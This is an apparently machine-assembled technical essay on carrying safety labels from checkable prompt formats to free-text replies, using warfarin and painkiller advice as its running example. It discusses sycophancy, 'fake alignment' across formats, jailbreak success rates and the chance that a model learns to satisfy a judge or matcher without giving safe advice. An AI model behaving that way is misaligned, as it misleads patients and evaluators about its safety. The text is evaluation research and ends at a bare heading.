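# Carrying safety labels from checkable prompt formats to open-ended ones

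## What it means to carry a safety label between prompt formats

People can ask a language model the same question in different formats. Developers who test a model often use a checkable format, such as a yes/no or multiple-choice prompt, because a program can compare the answer with a known correct one. Most users use an open-ended format, in which they ask in their own words and receive free text that has no answer key. A safety label is a judgement that a reply, or the behaviour it shows, is safe or unsafe in some stated respect. Carrying a label between formats means giving a free-text reply a label because the reply agrees with an answer that someone could check.

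Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The question "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" has a known answer, which is no. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's National Health Service tells patients to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin unless a doctor has agreed, because both raise the chance of bleeding. A program can put the question to any number of models and mark every answer.

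Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin and my back hurts, what should I take?" This message is realistic, since studies cited in *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* found that almost half of patients on warfarin have some ongoing pain, and that up to 24% of people taking it also had a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller, the family that includes ibuprofen. A good reply might suggest paracetamol at the lowest dose that works, and add the NHS warning that taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting further. A bad reply might recommend ibuprofen. Another reply could warn against ibuprofen but suggest naproxen, which is in the same family. That reply agrees with the checked answer about ibuprofen but is still dangerous. In *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism*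 (2025), a Danish study of 51,794 patients who took anticoagulants after a clot in a vein, the adjusted bleeding rate was 1.79 times as high with ibuprofen as without such painkillers, and 4.10 times as high with naproxen.

When a model's free-text reply agrees with its answer in a checkable format, the checked answer's label can be carried to the reply on the narrow point that both address. Labels carried this way can help to select training data or to decide which replies a person should read first. They cannot establish that the whole reply is safe, because a model can make the same mistake in both formats and because free text contains advice that the checkable question never covered. Claims about open-ended safety therefore still need independently labelled open-ended replies.

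### Why free-text replies are hard to label

Much of the harm a model can do comes from what it leaves out, and checkable questions are poorly suited to finding these omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on real requests that physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A yes/no question about ibuprofen cannot show that a model would leave ibuprofen out of a free-text reply, because the question already mentions the drug.

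Models also fail to apply what they know. The system tested in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) had enough medical knowledge to identify the relevant concerns in every case that had any, but it repeatedly misjudged the context. For instance, it treated a deliberate combination of doses as a duplicate prescription.

Scores in the two formats tend to move together across models. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which uses questions about hospital discharge summaries, the multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy of 23 models correlated at about 0.95. That is good evidence for ranking models by the cheaper multiple-choice format, but weak evidence about any single reply. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models the same patient, image and clinical question in both formats, across six scenarios. In this small sample, copying the multiple-choice verdict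 would have mislabelled 16 of the 42 free-text replies. Ten of the 16 failed in multiple choice but passed in free text, and the other six passed in multiple choice but failed in free text.

Someone therefore has to judge the free text itself, and experts are the obvious choice. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) had two pharmacists rate chatbot replies about warfarin and similar drugs without knowing which system wrote them. Their agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.84 on kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was highest for the completeness of reference answers written by experts and lowest for the completeness of ChatGPT's replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of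 29,511 cases, mostly where the reply was borderline. Part of that pattern follows from the definition of borderline, which is based on the physicians' own votes. Wu and colleagues also argue that experts who review a sample will miss rare, severe failures and cannot keep pace with new models.

A rubric, or written scoring guide, can make graders more consistent without making them right. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 clinical scenarios, and in most of them a model's caution conflicts with a patient's need. A detailed evaluation found harm from omission in 551 replies, but a model judge with a simpler rubric found none in 477 of them. Two physicians using the judge's rubric agreed with the judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blamed the rubric rather than the grader. But a model also performed the detailed evaluation, which covered only seven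 of the replies that the physicians graded. The evidence that the two methods disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that either is accurate.

Model judges are cheap to run and do well on overt harm. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a model judge and a human annotator on whether replies complied unsafely. Advice is harder to judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six model judges and found them unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge gave the same safety verdict across six languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement after correction for chance was 0.09, because it gave nearly everything the same verdict. Another judge marked most of the regulated advice as unsafe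 on the ground that a model should not give such advice at all. The naproxen reply is one of these harder cases because it reads as sensible and polite, and only one drug name makes it dangerous.

Checked labels are plentiful. For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a database of 28,781 drug interactions and 6,725 contraindications (conditions that rule a drug out) from medical websites. They used it to create 2,443 simulated consultations, each with a multiple-choice question. The correct option follows from the database, so no pharmacist has to read a model's answer to mark it.

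### Learning from labels that nobody checked

Machine learning has long dealt with this kind of imbalance through semi-supervised learning, which means training on a small set of labelled examples together with a larger unlabelled set. For the warfarin case, the labelled set might be a few thousand interaction questions with an answer key, and the unlabelled set might be a hundred thousand messages from patients.

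One way to use the unlabelled set is self-training. A model labels the examples itself, and developers then train it on these "pseudo-labels" as if they were true. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a working model on chosen examples, adjusting its parameters so that similar outputs become more probable. Self-training can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly labels "take ibuprofen" as safe advice, fine-tuning will make that advice more likely.

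Developers therefore try to filter out bad pseudo-labels, often by checking whether two sources agree. In co-training, a method from 1998, two classifiers supply labels to each other, each using a different description, or "view", of the same item. Consistency training applies a related idea to a single model, training it to respond similarly to related prompts.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for language models. The researchers had a model write an answer, then asked the same model to judge it in a true/false, yes/no or A/B prompt. They fine-tuned the model on the pairs in which the two responses agreed, using agreement instead of an answer key to select them. One of their six tasks was to answer harmful questions in a harmless way.

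### The chain from a checked answer to a tested model

The proposal to carry safety labels adds an answer key to a procedure of this kind. It has five links.

1. Developers collect checked labels by asking the model whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and comparing its answer with the key. The checkable format can itself be the one in error, as with a small model in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) that chose the wrong letter on cases it answered correctly in free text.

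2. A matching rule decides whether a free-text reply and a checkable answer say the same thing, so that "avoid ibuprofen, try paracetamol" counts as a match for "no". A rule that looks only for the warning about ibuprofen will also pass the reply that recommends naproxen.

3. An agreement constraint favours matching pairs, either as a filter that drops the others or as a term in the training objective that penalises disagreement. It cannot detect a shared error, which is a mistake that the model makes in both formats on the same item.

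4. Developers fine-tune the model on the carried labels, for example by training it on the replies that the chain has marked as safe. Training for agreement can strengthen a stable fault, as Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found when several such methods made flattering models more inclined to confirm users' mistakes.

5. Developers test the result on new open-ended replies, such as answers to patients' messages that played no part in training. If they score the test with the matching rule or the judge that produced the labels, the test will repeat the errors it should expose.

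### Three aims that need different evidence

Carried labels could be used to label an existing reply, change how a model replies, or estimate how often it replies unsafely. Proposals often don't distinguish between these aims, although a method can succeed at one and fail at another.

When reviewers label an existing reply, such as the logged answer to the patient with back pain, they judge whether that particular text was safe. Each label has to be right, because a wrong one may leave a patient on naproxen.

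When developers use labels to train a model to reply differently, they can tolerate some wrong labels, provided the errors do not all push the model in the same direction. The goal is better advice for future patients, which accurate labels do not guarantee. Once training has changed the model, labels on its old replies no longer describe how it behaves.

Estimating how often a model replies unsafely concerns a rate over many prompts. Africa and Mani define a rate of this kind for misaligned behaviour, and the same form serves for unsafe replies:

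Risk = E[ P( M(Y(x)) = 1 | x ) ], with x drawn from D

D is the population of prompts, x is one prompt from it, Y(x) is the model's reply, and M equals 1 when the reply is unsafe. The formula averages the chance of an unsafe reply over the prompts in D. The result depends on D, so a rate measured on tidy questions about drug pairs may not hold for the messages that patients write.

Estimating the rate of unsafe replies is different from labelling each reply correctly. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. A method that misses ten of the 30 and wrongly flags ten safe replies still produces the correct rate of 3%. A method that labels every reply safe gets 97% of its labels right but produces a rate of zero.

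### How a model can agree with itself and be wrong

A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and then tells a patient on warfarin who has back pain to take ibuprofen. The two answers agree, but both are wrong. The value of agreement therefore depends on whether someone knows the correct answer.

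| Answer to the yes/no question | Advice in free text | With an answer key | With agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Avoid ibuprofen | Reply is safe on this point | Filter keeps the pair |
| Yes | Take ibuprofen | Reply is unsafe | Filter keeps the pair |
| No | Take ibuprofen | Reply contradicts a correct answer | Filter drops the pair |
| Yes | Avoid ibuprofen | The yes/no answer is the wrong one | Filter drops the pair |

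With an answer key, agreement is useful even when the model is wrong, because an error in the checkable answer reveals the error in the free text. Without the key, two matching wrong answers can't be distinguished from two matching right ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent when both responses are wrong. They also found that answers from consistent pairs scored 10% higher than answers from inconsistent ones on their question-answering task, so agreement carries some information.

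In medicine, there is a serious risk that a model will make the same mistake in both formats, because it answers both prompts from what it learned from the same texts. Rayeed (2026), in *LABEL*, found that Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts mention a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models' knowledge has the same gap. Rephrasing the question does not fill that gap, and the resulting errors can sound confident. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot that reported "no major interactions" between a proposed antidepressant and the ibuprofen the patient was already taking, a combination with a well-documented bleeding risk. If that model also answered "yes" when asked whether the two drugs are safe together, an agreement filter would keep the pair of answers.

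A model can give a correct checked answer without considering the patient. For example, it may say "no" to ibuprofen because it has memorised the drug's link with warfarin. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested for this by changing a patient detail so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. Mean accuracy across 28 models was 63.6% on ordinary guideline questions and 45.1% on the altered ones, and models often acknowledged the new detail in their reasoning but kept the old verdict. The NHS advice on warfarin has a similar condition, since it allows a doctor to approve ibuprofen for a particular patient. A model that does not account for the approval could answer "no" for that patient in both formats, so its answers would agree but both miss the exception.

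## How measured safety changes with the answer format

Before developers train a model to be consistent across answer formats, they need to know how consistent it already is. If a model that picks the safe option usually writes a safe reply too, its checked answers are evidence about its free text, and training can build on that link. If its choices and replies often differ in safety, training has to create the link before safety labels can be carried from one format to the other.

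On the same questions, average safety scores differ between answer formats by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and some models' scores differ by more than 30. Part of that difference comes from how researchers score each format, and training models to answer consistently across formats would not remove that part.

### The same items in two formats

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items as multiple-choice questions, and again with the options removed. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once through a pipeline in which three calls answered the whole question and a fourth combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 evaluations. The pipeline hardly changed the scores, so the table pools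 the direct and pipeline results.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting a user's stated opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

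In free text, the models scored as safer on all three safety benchmarks but less accurate on MMLU. Applying the same correction for format to every benchmark would therefore give a wrong result on at least one of them. The small gap on facts about AI systems could be due to chance, because with only ten items the uncertainty is about 15 points either way.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% in multiple choice and 60.0% in free text, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% and 75.0%, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format. Taken at face value, the Opus scores are 59 passes out of 140 in multiple choice and 105 in free text, so copying its multiple-choice labels to its free-text answers would have mislabeled at least 46 of them.

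### Two formats, two ways of scoring

Those scores are not fully comparable, because the two formats were graded differently. A program marked the multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the free-text answers, using a separate rubric for each benchmark. The prompt, the reply and the grader all changed together, so the gap is a difference between two whole procedures. Gringras therefore treats it as a result of how safety was measured, not as a change in how safe the models are.

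The checks on the judge do not explain the largest gap. A model that audited 30 free-text BBQ replies found no lenient verdicts. GPT-5.2 rescored a further sample and agreed with 90% of the original labels, but that sample came from a different part of the study. Neither check covers the free-text sycophancy replies. People could resolve this by regrading those replies without seeing the judge's verdicts.

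Hedging does not explain most of the gap Gringras found between multiple-choice and free-text scores on BBQ. A model that hedged everywhere might look unbiased in free text on the ambiguous items, whose passages do not contain the answer, because the unbiased reply is that nobody can tell. Those items accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. On the 28 items whose passage did contain the answer, the gap was wider than average, with 91.1% correct in multiple choice and 99.3% in free text.

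Removing the options can also spoil a question. Three of the MMLU items referred to the missing options. Excluding those three reduced the multiple-choice advantage in direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

A separate experiment in the same study tested AI systems that split a task into parts, send each part to a separate call and then merge the results. Across 60,112 evaluations, this arrangement lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, and the calls that handled the parts usually no longer included the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, with an instruction to consider them. Four of the five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing. The same program scored every version, so the recovery did not come from a change in scoring. Removing the options lowered scores here but raised them in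 the format experiment, which suggests that their effect depends on the rest of the procedure.

### Models that answer safely but choose badly

Wang, Teng and colleagues had noticed the gap three years earlier. For *Fake Alignment* (2023), they wrote pairs of open-ended and multiple-choice questions about fairness, personal harm, the law, privacy and civic behaviour. One pair, shown in the version published in 2024, asks what the model would do with a lost wallet containing money. The multiple-choice question adds two replies, one in favour of returning the wallet and one in favour of keeping the money.

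GPT-4 judged the free-text replies of the 14 tested models to be safe on 85% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. Their multiple-choice scores ranged from 96% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 11% for MOSS-SFT. As a control, the researchers put 100 science questions in both formats, and the average scores were much closer, at 76.2% for multiple choice and 81.5% for free text. They concluded that the models could handle multiple choice in general but had not learned to apply safety there. They called this "mismatched generalization", meaning that safety training covers fewer kinds of prompt than a model's general abilities do, so the model learns the style of a safe reply without learning what makes it safe.

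Wang and colleagues also proposed two scores. For item i, let O_i be 1 if the free-text reply is safe and M_i be 1 if the multiple-choice answer is right, and let the bracket equal 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't:

Consistency score = (1/n) Σ [O_i = M_i]

Consistent safety score = (1/n) Σ ½(O_i + M_i) · [O_i = M_i]

The consistency score counts items that the model either passes in both formats or fails in both. The consistent safety score counts only those it passes in both, so subtracting it from the consistency score gives the share of items the model fails in both.

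The researchers offer the consistent safety score as a corrected estimate of how well aligned a model is. But if a model's free-text answers always pass, this score equals its multiple-choice accuracy and includes any error the multiple-choice test introduced. For example, Baichuan2-13B scored 100% in free text and 45.3% in multiple choice, so its corrected score is also 45.3%.

The marking rule probably lowered some of the multiple-choice safety scores. Wang and colleagues repeated each safety question with the options in different positions, and counted it as passed only if the model chose correctly every time. With two options in two orders, a model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the questions, and one that always picked the first option would pass none. Three of the 14 models scored below 25%. A habit of favouring one position could produce such scores without any preference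 for harm. The control does not rule this out, because the researchers describe swapping the options only for the safety questions. Scores could also change without any training. Baichuan2-7B's rose from 20% to 47% when the researchers prompted it to assess each option before choosing.

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, tested judging and generating separately on a larger scale. They started from 1,442 harmful requests and tested 13 models in four ways. Each model responded to the plain request, responded to the request with jailbreak text meant to defeat its safeguards, chose between a refusal and a harmful reply, and judged whether a given reply was safe. The table shows how often five of the models failed.

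| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak | Choosing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 11.8% | 56.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 43.0% |

How well a model chose safe answers poorly predicted how safely it wrote when faced with jailbreaks. Mistral 7B was far better than Llama 2 7B at choosing safe answers, but jailbreaks succeeded against it four times as often. Llama 3 8B was the worst of the 13 models at choosing safe answers and the second-best at resisting jailbreaks.

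Scoring explains some of these failures, but only a small share for most models. Mou and colleagues counted a refusal to choose as a wrong answer. Such refusals accounted for 13.9 of the 31.6 percentage points in Llama 2 13B's failure rate, but only 3.6 of 56.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.2 of 20.5 for ChatGPT. The free-text scores depended heavily on the judge. On one set of jailbreak prompts, ChatGPT's failure rate was 14.9% when judged by Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, and 38.7% when judged by ChatGPT itself. However, all four judges in the comparison ranked the six models in the same order.

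### Predicting a model's rank and predicting its replies

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about multiple choice in *SafetyBench*. From their benchmark of 11,435 questions, they took 70 hard ones that at least one of six models had got wrong, and rewrote each in two ways. One original question asks which of several listed actions will safely stop food drying out in a microwave. In the "constrained" rewrite, a user lists the same actions and asks which are good. In the open-ended rewrite, the user asks only what to do. The researchers judged the safety of the replies to both rewrites themselves.

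Across the six models, multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.99 with safety on the constrained version and at 0.91 with safety on the open-ended one. As with *EHRNote-ChatQA*, these correlations are evidence about models, not single replies. Baichuan-chat-13B chose correctly on 16 of the 70 questions but replied safely to 53 of the open-ended versions, so it gave at least 37 safe replies to questions where it had chosen the wrong answer. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, gave at least nine.

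*SafetyBench* also gives the best evidence that part of the format gap is real. The same people judged both the constrained and open-ended replies, yet every model did better on the open-ended ones, by 16 to 37 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model tends not to raise an unsafe idea on its own, but may accept one that the question supplies.

Patients supply unsafe ideas too. Someone on warfarin might write, "I've got ibuprofen and naproxen in the cupboard, which is better for my back?" This free-text question works like a multiple-choice question in which every option is bad. A model's checked answer about ibuprofen probably predicts its reply to this patient better than its reply to one who asks only what to take.

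### How multiple choice misrecords an answer

A checked label can be wrong if the program misreads the model's choice. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models to multiple-choice questions and record the option chosen in each. They compared these records with the results of a common shortcut, which ignores the written reply and takes the option letter that the model rates as most probable for its first token, or unit of text. The shortcut's agreement with the readers had a kappa of 0.94 when the prompt required a fixed answer format and 0.75 when the models could write freely.

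Reading the whole reply works better but still leaves errors. Some replies supported one option and then named another, and some gave the letter of one option with the text of a different one. For replies in which the models reasoned first, average accuracy was 57.6% with a program that searched for set phrases and 60.3% with a model trained to extract answers. In the warfarin case, a reply might explain the bleeding risk correctly and then end with the letter for "safe". A program that recorded only the letter would mark the answer wrong, and might carry an "unsafe" label over to sound free-text advice.

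The order of the options also matters. Earlier studies reviewed by Molfese and colleagues found that models tend to choose options in certain positions, and that reordering the options can change which model ranks first. If a model's multiple-choice answer changes when the options are reordered, it is weak evidence of what the model will write.

The answer options alone can also reveal which one is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 83% accuracy on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A model that sees the question can answer without these clues, so the figures don't measure how often models rely on them.

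Safety questions may be especially easy to answer from style alone. In the published examples from *Fake Alignment*, the safe option tends to open with an apology and the harmful one with eager agreement. Mou and colleagues built their harmful options by writing a compliant first sentence and having a model continue it. A model could do well on such pairs by preferring the apologetic reply, but that preference would not help it spot polite advice to take naproxen.

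In *Fake Alignment*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on multiple-choice safety questions, which raised the consistent safety scores of nearly all of them to around 80% or more. The models had already passed between 85% and 99% of the open-ended questions, so most of the improvement must have come from multiple choice, where a preference for apologies might have been enough to raise the scores. Training on free text transferred poorly to multiple choice. When they fine-tuned two models on safe free-text answers to the test questions themselves, both reached 100% in free text, but their multiple-choice scores changed by only +12 and −4 points.

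Chandak and colleagues also measured agreement item by item, using hard mathematics problems whose free-text answers a program can verify. For one model, multiple-choice marks agreed with the verified free-text results at only 0.26 on a kappa-like scale. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without the options. When DeepSeek V3 graded the free-text answers, its marks agreed with the verified results at 0.72 without the answer key and 0.98 with it.

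### Which gaps an agreement constraint could close

The gap that researchers measure combines a difference in behaviour with a difference in scoring error:

Measured gap = (p_O − p_M) + (e_O − e_M)

Here p_O is the true share of safe free-text replies and p_M is the true share of correct choices. The judge overstates the first share by e_O, and the answer-reading program overstates the second by e_M. Training for agreement can change the first bracket, but only better scoring can shrink the second, for example by recording refusals separately, swapping the options or giving the judge the answer key. Developers who train on scores that contain these errors may teach the model to write whatever the judge passes.

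The size of the gap does not show how many items disagree, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *ClinEdge*, for instance, had 16 mismatches, but its two totals differed by only four. An agreement constraint applies to individual pairs, so the number of mismatches matters more than the difference between the two averages.

A constraint can help when both prompts ask for the same judgement and a careful reader finds that the answers conflict. For example, a model might say ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin and then recommend it to a patient on warfarin. Even then, the direction of the correction matters. In the sycophancy test, Opus resisted the user's opinion more often in free text than in multiple choice. If the judge was right, training its free-text replies to match its multiple-choice answers would make it more sycophantic. With an answer key, developers can avoid this by discarding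 the wrong choices before they use any as training targets.

Some differences in a model's behavior between formats should remain. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In multiple choice, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in free text, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the others. The instruction to reply with only a letter accounted for most of the drop in refusals. Larger models may behave differently, but for these two, a correct choice was evidence of knowledge and did not predict whether the model would refuse in free text. To make the two formats agree, developers would have to make the model either refuse the multiple-choice questions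 or answer the dangerous free-text requests.

Developers can sort these cases before training by having the same people read both answers to a sample of items, including any reasoning the model wrote before choosing. If the readers find two answers consistent but their scores differ, the scoring needs improvement. Pairs that the readers find in conflict are candidates for the constraint, as long as both prompts asked for the same thing.

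## Deciding when a choice and a free-text reply agree

Developers who want a model's choices to agree with its free-text replies must first define agreement, because a one-word yes/no answer can't be identical to a paragraph written to a patient. Co-training and most other multi-view methods don't have this problem, because their classifiers choose from the same list of labels.

One way to check whether a choice and a free-text reply agree is to use a matching rule that sorts both into shared categories, such as "avoid ibuprofen" and "ibuprofen is fine". The answer key still applies, but the rule introduces sorting errors. Another way is to have the model judge its own reply in a yes/no prompt. This needs no matching rule, but there is no answer key for the verdict. With either method, agreement lets you carry over only the part of a safety label that the checkable question covers.

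### Sorting both outputs into shared categories

The first approach predates language models. *Multi-View Learning over Structured and Non-Identical Outputs* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2008) considers two programs that label words with parts of speech. One has the label "noun" and the other the narrower label "singular noun". The programs cannot give identical labels, but "noun" is compatible with "singular noun" and "verb" is not.

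Their solution is to give each program a function, g, that maps its labels to a common set of categories, and to ask for agreement only on the categories. If y is an output and z a category, the probability that program i assigns to z is the sum over all the outputs that map to it:

p_i(z) = Σ p_i(y), over every y with g_i(y) = z

The penalty for disagreement is the Bhattacharyya distance between the two sets of category probabilities:

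B = −log Σ √( p₁(z) · p₂(z) ), summed over the categories z

B is zero when the two programs give every category the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Training minimises each program's usual loss on its labelled examples, plus a multiple of the average B on unlabelled examples.

In the warfarin case, g₁ is trivial because "no" means "avoid ibuprofen". g₂ is the matching rule, and it has to assign every possible paragraph to a category, so it needs a category for replies that never mention ibuprofen.

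Suppose a model answers "no" to the ibuprofen question with probability 0.9. In free text, it advises the patient to avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol with probability 0.5, to avoid ibuprofen and take naproxen with probability 0.3, and to take ibuprofen with probability 0.2. The rule puts the first two replies in the same category, "avoid ibuprofen", which has a total probability of 0.8. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the best compromise gives each category a probability proportional to √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities in the two formats, and leaves the proportions within each category unchanged. Here the compromise for "avoid ibuprofen" is 0.86. Training for agreement would therefore raise the probability of the dangerous naproxen reply from 0.30 to 0.32, because the rule counts it as a match.

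One of their experiments shows the same limit. They trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts. The first had separate labels for PC hardware, Mac hardware, Middle East politics and baseball, and the second merged politics and baseball into one label. With 500 training examples, the agreement method reduced the share of PC posts mistaken for Mac posts, a distinction both classifiers made, from 16.5% to 10.9%. The share of politics posts mistaken for baseball, a distinction only the first could make, went from 3.2% to 3.4%. That error was rare to begin with, so there was less room to improve.

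Most of the overall gain came from combining the two classifiers' predictions on new posts, and little came from training them to agree. A chatbot that sends users its free-text reply without also using the checkable format would miss most of a similar gain.

### How often matching rules make mistakes

For a language model's replies, the matching rule is usually another language model, which can be small if it sees the correct answer. On the mathematics problems that Chandak and colleagues used, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the verified results, almost the same as DeepSeek V3. When stronger models judged exam answers without seeing the correct answer, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, which is the more dangerous kind of error for safety labels.

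Two recent studies report similar rates of agreement in grading answers to factual questions. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), a program read the answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions, and a panel of three models compared free-text answers with a reference. The resulting labels matched people's labels on 95.33% of 200 sampled responses. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three model judges graded 850 free-text answers to questions about the news and were unanimous on 94.7% of them. This second figure measures only agreement among the judges, which can all make the same mistake.

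The effect of a 5% error rate depends heavily on how developers use the labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies recommend ibuprofen, and the matcher is right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies. It will flag about 28 of the 30 bad replies and about 49 of the 970 good ones, so more than 60% of its flags will be wrong. But of the roughly 923 replies it passes, only about two will recommend ibuprofen. The same matcher could therefore be good enough to select training examples but too unreliable to label individual replies as unsafe.

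Safety advice is also harder to match than the answers in these tests. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without their options, which removed more than half of the items. A patient's question about back pain has many acceptable answers. Some are conditional, such as "avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it", which follows the NHS advice but fits neither "yes" nor "no". A matching rule for medical advice needs a separate category for such replies.

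A model might also learn to exploit the rule. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether their matchers would accept vague answers or answers that list several possibilities. If they do, developers who train a model on replies that pass the matcher would be rewarding such answers.

### Asking a model to judge its own reply

Li and colleagues (2023) avoided the matching problem by putting the reply into the checkable prompt. For their task on harmful questions, a "generator" prompt asked the model for a harmless reply to a question such as how to speed up global warming. A "validator" prompt then showed the same model the reply and asked whether it was harmful, yes or no. The two responses are consistent if the model judges that its reply is what the first prompt requested.

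In this simple form, the test is easy to pass. A model that calls every text harmless, or every answer correct, will always agree with itself and score 100%. Li and colleagues prevented this by adding randomness in one of two places:

- **In the request.** The generator prompt asks at random for either a harmless or a harmful reply, or in arithmetic for a right or a wrong answer. The consistent verdict changes with the request, so a model that always says "harmless" scores about 50%.
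- **In the order of the options.** The validator prompt shows two texts as A and B in random order and asks, for example, which is funnier. A model that always picks A also scores about 50%.

The first method works only if the model will write harmful text. Li and colleagues reported no consistency scores on harmful questions for OpenAI's GPT models, because those models gave the same stock reply whatever they were asked to do. Current safety-trained models may cause the same problem.

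The researchers then filtered out the inconsistent pairs and fine-tuned the model on the remaining replies and verdicts. They used the improved model to produce new pairs, more of which passed the filter, and fine-tuned the original model on the new set. As a control, they fine-tuned a model on all the pairs, unfiltered. The table shows the results on harmful questions for Alpaca-30B, an open model that was much less consistent than the GPT models of the time. GPT-4 graded the generator's replies.

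| Version of Alpaca-30B | Consistency | Validator accuracy | Generator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| Self-training without a filter | 53.5% | 0.914 | 0.752 |
| Consistency fine-tuning, round 1 | 79.7% | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| Round 2 | 82.0% | 0.964 | 0.873 |
| Round 3 | 82.8% | 0.967 | 0.837 |

In the control, self-training without a filter produced about half of the validator's improvement but none of the generator's, so the filter seems to have made the replies safer. Consistency was a poor guide to when to stop training, because in the third round it rose slightly while the quality of the replies fell.

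The gains partly carried over to new subjects. After training on questions about topics such as race and the law, the model's consistency on topics such as the environment and psychology was 89.9%, compared with 75.3% for the original model. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, benefited less. Its consistency on harmful questions rose from 58.1% to 71.2%, but its validator's accuracy was only 0.851, compared with 0.899 after self-training without a filter. Li and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's responses were so poor that even the consistent pairs were bad training data.

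These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than current ones. Later safety work also shows a gap between judging and writing. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that for about 5% of harmful queries, a model recognised the content as harmful but still produced a toxic response.

More recently, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a reason for caution about consistency itself. They ran 12 generate-then-judge tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that more often agreed with themselves reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy on medical exam questions.

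That result is about differences between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The between-model result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it provides little evidence on whether a consistency filter can pick out a given model's better replies. The comparison covered only ten models and included no experiment that changed their consistency, so it also can't establish that consistency causes mistakes.

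### Comparing all the candidate replies

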